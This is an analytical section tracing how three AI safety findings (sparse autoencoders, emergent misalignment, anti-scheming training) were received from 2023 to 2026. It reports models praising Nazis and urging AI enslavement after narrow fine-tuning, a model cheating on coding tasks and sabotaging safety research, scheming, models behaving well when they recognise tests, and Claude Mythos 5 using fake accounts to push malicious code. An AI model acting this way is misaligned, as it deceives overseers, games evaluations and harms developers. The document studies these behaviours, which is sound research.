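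## Three safety findings and how they were received, 2023 to 2026

Tracking individual findings from their announcement to later research can suggest whether filters change what researchers believe, but it can't isolate the filters' effect. Famous laboratories get attention for almost anything they publish, some results deserve all the attention they get, and researchers correct early mistakes whether or not anybody promoted them. Surveys, funding decisions and stated research priorities are better evidence of belief than social media posts, but they are scarce.

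### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers call each slot in some of these lists a neuron. They once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads its concepts over combinations of neurons. Suppose a tiny model has two neurons, A and B. Both fire for a cat, only A fires for a car, and only B fires for a ship. A researcher who looks only at A can't tell whether the text is about a cat or a car, but one who looks at both neurons can.

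A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a dictionary of "features", usually many more than there are neurons, and describes each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the pattern of neurons that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Training looks for the dictionary that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

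‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of x, and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them. In the example, an SAE could describe a cat as "car plus ship", since that also makes both neurons fire. But if every pattern has length 1, the second term is 2λ for that combination and only 1.41λ for a separate cat feature.

The formula doesn't measure whether the features match concepts the model uses or whether they are useful. Researchers have to test both separately.

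### The enthusiasm of 2023 and 2024

*Towards Monosemanticity* reported experiments on only a small language model, but in its announcement, Anthropic's team wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. That came close to calling the scientific problem solved. A later reviewer on LessWrong credited the paper with shaping the field's research.

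Popular coverage was livelier. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* said that Anthropic claimed to have "gazed inside an AI and seen its soul", and warned that the post's author might barely understand the paper.

In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of features. One corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model identify itself as the bridge. A commenter on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a LessWrong post about the result, recommended browsing the 1,000 random features that Anthropic had published from each run. Those give a better idea of the average feature than one memorable example does. Another commenter remembered looking for them soon after the release and finding only a job advertisement.

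Anthropic's own publicity included some caution. The information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* says that the method lets people work out what a model is thinking "to some limited degree".

The excitement showed up in research priorities. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. This shows that a leading group had committed heavily to another laboratory's idea. It doesn't prove that the team considered the method a success, since researchers also study methods because they are uncertain about them.

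### Google DeepMind's negative results

The same team changed course in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Rohin Shah of the Alignment Newsletter, had reasoned that if a method might one day expose deception, it should already be useful for something. They chose the task of recognising prompts in which the user wants something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguises the request.

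The team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to make a yes-or-no classification. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers, while the SAE probes could use only one feature or a small set of them. The training data had 4,046 prompts, and the hardest test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. The team expected the SAE probes to handle this change better, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

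Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team also gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstruction of the activations in place of the originals. This probe also did worse, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information about harmful intent.

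One result favoured SAEs, which revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the linear probe, which outperformed the SAEs, might have learned to detect brackets. However, the team thought it could have found the problem without SAEs.

Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for now, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. One experiment alone would not have led them to do this, but other groups had recently reported similarly disappointing results from using SAEs to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour. The summary at the top of the post includes the main caveats, that SAEs are not useless and that the team will keep them as one tool among others.

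The post collects findings that the team didn't consider suitable for a paper. A digest that covers only arXiv, or a feed that requires an arXiv number, would therefore have omitted one of the most consequential negative results in interpretability. Forum readers were much more likely to see it.

### Where were the earlier negative results?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which appeared a month before DeepMind's post, also found that SAE probes did worse than simpler methods. It noted that other researchers had published few negative results about using SAEs for practical tasks. A year later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) referred to a growing number of such results and added their own. They found that SAEs recovered 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known.

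Negative results may have been scarce early on because researchers had not yet compared SAEs with strong enough methods. This is a more ordinary explanation than researchers leaving negative results unpublished or feeds hiding them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team that wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describes several promising results for SAEs that fooled the team. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they built a stronger method for comparison, even though they had wanted SAEs to win. An encouraging result can therefore be wrong before any feed or summary spreads it, and in this case the researchers who corrected it had been enthusiasts.

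Laboratory prestige probably helped SAEs spread, since the best-known results came from Anthropic. It also helped the correction spread, since that came from Google DeepMind, which is equally well known. The method was also useful for exploring models, as even its critics grant. Filters may have added to the excitement, but nothing in the record shows that they caused it.

The positive result has also stayed in circulation. In May 2026, more than a year after DeepMind's post, a podcast retold the Claude Sonnet result under the title *Finding Millions of Readable Concepts Inside a Real, Deployed AI Model* (2026). Someone who reads only the title won't learn that anyone doubts the method.

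### The 2026 case for reading neurons directly

SAEs were meant to solve a problem with neurons, and in 2026 several groups questioned how serious that problem was. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a description based on neurons can be as sparse as one based on SAE features, meaning that it needs no more active parts to account for what the model does.

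Nine months after that, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that a critic later described as viral. It argued that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. The famous tangled neurons in an old image model came largely from faults in the model's design and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

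Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Roughly another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. According to the essay, much of what looks like a random mixture can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

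The essay describes itself as informal and a working hypothesis, and its checks on Qwen as preliminary. A note explains that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations get. Cammarata had taken the number out of a draft, but put a rough figure back before publication because careful early reviewers felt lost without one.

The title has none of these caveats, and some coverage went further. On October 16, Leiphone ran the Chinese headline *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, which says that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The 99% seems to come from the last layer of the image model. Even Cammarata's headline estimate for the language model is 90%.

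Anthropic's November posts support part of the argument using a different measure. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

A summary that left out "at once" and said that only 1% of neurons mix concepts would be wrong. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These two uses occur at different times, so the new finding is compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

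In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also gave neurons the test that SAEs failed, choosing the neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This is a respectable result, since neurons need no extra training or labels, but it doesn't reverse DeepMind's finding that a simple trained probe is hard to beat at detection.

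Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) as a technical companion to the essay. The paper concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that the paper's sparsity figures came from a single model. Keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each chosen part of that model raised the prediction error by only 2.9%.

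inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 other open models and counted how many neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each piece of text. Whether larger models are "cleaner" depends on which of these two numbers one cares about. The study also tests how many neurons matter and not whether people can read them, so its own title goes further than its results.

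In its first week, this reply had a karma score of 1 and no comments. That score would have kept it out of the LessWrong podcast feeds, and far fewer people probably saw it than read the essay. Its author is much less well known than Cammarata, the post is short, and readers may have found it unconvincing, so the gap in attention doesn't show that the reply was treated unfairly. Still, most readers of the original claim are unlikely to come across this objection.

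It is too early to tell whether research priorities have moved towards neurons. Shone and Dunlap wrote in November that few current tools are built on neurons, and they listed SAEs and similar methods first among those most tools use instead. The field as a whole had evidently not abandoned SAEs, although DeepMind's change of plan in 2025 is well documented. The quick succession of papers on neurons isn't clear evidence of the essay's influence either. Anthropic's paper came out less than six weeks after Leiphone's article, so work on it had probably begun before the article.

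### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley, Owain Evans (who directs the nonprofit TruthfulAI) and their colleagues gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, claimed that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice, although none of this was in the training examples. The finding became known as emergent misalignment.

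The experiment had good controls. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and the misalignment mostly disappeared if the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. When the examples contained insecure code only after a trigger phrase, the other bad behaviour also appeared only after that phrase.

Betley said the discovery began with an earlier project on whether models can describe what they have learned. When the team asked a model trained on insecure code how aligned it was with human values, it gave itself a low score. The score appeared in a table in the earlier paper, and the later paper developed this clue into a result with a name and a story.

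News of the paper spread quickly. Evans announced it in a thread on X, and Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) appeared a day later with a headline about a "misanthropic nazi". In a talk later that year, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans assumed that much of the audience had first seen the paper on X.

The finding lost some of its caveats as it spread. According to the abstract, all the retrained models behaved inconsistently and sometimes acted aligned. Ethan Mollick, a business professor with a large following, posted the abstract but wrote above it that the models "become completely misaligned". Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his newsletter's round-up of the reactions, *On Emergent Misalignment*, that even on the question about ruling the world, only about half of the answers were misaligned. His readers therefore saw a limit on the finding that readers of Mollick's post would have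 had to look for.

### What the experts had expected

Before releasing the paper, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, some real and some invented, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result.

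Evans later called it a "little survey", so it can't show precisely what the whole field believed. It is still unusually valuable because many people on X called the result obvious after the announcement, and without the survey nobody could have told whether they had expected it or only thought so afterwards. Asking researchers today what they used to believe about SAEs would have the same problem.

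The survey also shows that a retelling can change even a minor fact. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) places the survey before the experiments, but the team already had the experimental results and included them in the list. The word "pre-registered" may have caused the mistake. It means that researchers record their plan before collecting data, in this case the survey answers.

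People who were surprised by the result drew different conclusions from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, hadn't expected it either, but thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if training a model to write bad code also makes it cruel, its good qualities may be linked too, which could keep early AI systems well behaved for longer. He called this extremely speculative. Anyone counting how often alarming results spread has to decide whether to record this one as bad news, since some of the people who shared it read it as partly good.

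### Which parts held up

Later work supported the basic finding and made it more worrying in some respects. Evans reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1. He called the original setup "somewhat artificial, contrived" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, which Qureshi (2026) recorded in summer 2026. Researchers at Anthropic then used a setup much closer to the company's normal training. As their model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it developed other bad behaviour, including attempts to sabotage safety research.

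Soligo and colleagues offer an explanation. They found that general misalignment fits the training data more efficiently than the narrow bad behaviour alone, and is more stable when they disturb the model slightly. They could train a model to learn only the narrow behaviour, but they had to add a penalty for changing its other behaviour.

Other studies narrowed the claim:

- *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that the worst affected of the original freely downloadable models was misaligned only 6% of the time.
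- *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a copy of the GPT-4o model that answered the question about ruling the world by promising to make kindness mandatory. The original paper had already reported that answers vary, so this doesn't contradict it.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others.
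- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect to be considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples appeared to cure the model almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

Soligo and colleagues call emergent misalignment robust, and *An Emergent Mirage* questions whether it is, but they mean different things by "robust". Soligo's team found new datasets that cause the effect more reliably, while *An Emergent Mirage* shows that small details of a dataset can change how long the effect lasts. Both teams produced misaligned models, but someone who saw only the two titles could easily think that one paper had refuted the other.

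All this makes filters a poor explanation for the paper's success. TruthfulAI is a nonprofit, not a big AI company, so prestige explains less here than for SAEs. The result was new and surprising, other groups could reproduce it, and it concerned a risk that developers care about. X probably determined how fast people heard about it, but research this useful would likely have become well known anyway.

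The paper clearly influenced what researchers worked on. OpenAI and Anthropic both published follow-up studies, and Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of the DeepMind researchers who had set SAEs aside, were co-authors with Soligo. Tice and colleagues also used emergent misalignment to test their own method. A second survey could show whether researchers have become better at predicting results of this kind, but there is none on record.

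### Anti-scheming training

A scheming model pursues its own goals while hiding this from people. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a way to reduce scheming. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert action before doing a task. According to Intelligibberish's *The Defeat Device*, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

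This result is not clearly positive, because a model might also score well by recognising the tests and behaving only while it thinks someone is watching. Intelligibberish reports that the trained models became two to five times more aware of being evaluated, though that range deserves some caution given the site's mistake about the survey.

A little arithmetic shows how much recognition could matter. Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises. The rate that researchers measure is then

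measured rate = r × (rate in recognised tests) + (1 − r) × (rate in other tests)

The fall in the measured rate from 13% to 0.4% is hard to explain by test recognition alone, unless o3 recognised nearly all the tests. Suppose the training had no effect except in tests that o3 recognised, where it now behaved perfectly. o3 would then have to recognise about 97% of the tests to produce the fall. If it recognised only half of them, its rate in the other half could be at most 0.8%, still far below the original 13%.

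The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in 2026. The paper reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model really recognised 96% of tests, a measured covert-action rate of 0.4% would be compatible with covert action in as many as 10% of the tests it didn't recognise.

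That calculation doesn't describe Mythos 5.2 or o3, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced of it, and a model that suspects a test may act just as it would otherwise. But the calculation does show why the same low score is weaker evidence than it would be for a model that seldom notices tests.

There is less evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit, in which investigators looked at the model's internal activity. They linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing about how those choices changed. The awareness could have made the model more honest, more cautious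 or more likely to mention the test.

During one of the UK institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Later models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

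### A caveat that made news

Coverage has preserved the caveat about recognising tests much better than most caveats. Intelligibberish, which is not a cautious source, exaggerated it rather than omitting it. It gave the caveat more space than the improvement and concluded that training had produced better deceivers, but a model can get better at spotting tests without intending to deceive anyone.

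Policy researchers have also taken up the finding that models can recognise tests. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, treats it as a reason for policymakers to act. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that this ability makes evaluations less valuable as evidence, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding it. In December, AIAIAI.FYI ran the headline *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), and reported that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehaviour.

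There is no sign that the 0.4% figure persuaded researchers that they had solved scheming. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the UK institute's figures, states plainly that alignment is not solved. The institute lists the monitoring of AI agents as a priority, but this is poor evidence of one paper's influence, because several companies had found that models recognise tests, and the institute had its own incident to learn from.

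OpenAI's size probably helped the anti-scheming work get noticed, but the result would have been important whoever published it. Its caveat became more prominent as newer models made it more relevant, which looks like ordinary science working reasonably well. If filters had favoured only the positive side of the result, the caveat would probably have faded.

### Positive, negative and alarming results compared

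Bad news can spread too. Emergent misalignment spread at least as readily as the success of SAEs, and it fits *Paper Espresso*'s finding that Hugging Face voters favor surprising combinations. Both results also came with an example that was easy to picture. The SAE work had a model that described itself as a bridge, and emergent misalignment had one that suggested inviting Nazis to dinner.

A caveat may also be more likely to survive if it makes a good story in itself, as "the model knows it is being tested" does. Prominent retellings dropped the less striking "only in the last layer of one image model" and "sometimes acting aligned". These cases suggest that dull limits on scope are more likely to be lost than alarming caveats. Tests of AI-written summaries measure how often caveats disappear, but seldom which kinds. Two or three examples can't establish the pattern, but anyone with a set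 of papers and their summaries could check it by sorting the caveats by kind before counting how many disappear.

DeepMind's SAE post shows that a negative result can matter a great deal without being a formal paper. But it had advantages that most negative results lack, since it came from a famous team, contradicted that team's own hopes, and ended with a decision. The critical posts by inneratom-ai and cheema had karma scores of 1 and 2 when they were only days or weeks old. They also may not have been as good, so we can learn little about karma from the comparison. It does give us reason to doubt that an unknown researcher's failed replication would be received as DeepMind's post was.

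These three cases are also a biased sample. The section includes them because many people noticed them, whereas a negative result that the filters hid in 2023 would have left no record of its reception to study. If filters do most of their harm by hiding papers, case studies of well-known papers will make the filters look better than they are.

The best evidence about belief in any of these cases came from a few researchers who judged a list of possible results before they knew the answer. This took little effort, and other teams could do the same. A team with an unpublished negative result about a popular method could ask colleagues to predict it, then ask a similar group a year later what the evidence shows. If the second group still expected the method to work, and had mostly heard about it through posts and summaries, that would be much better evidence of a filter's effect than any available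 so far.
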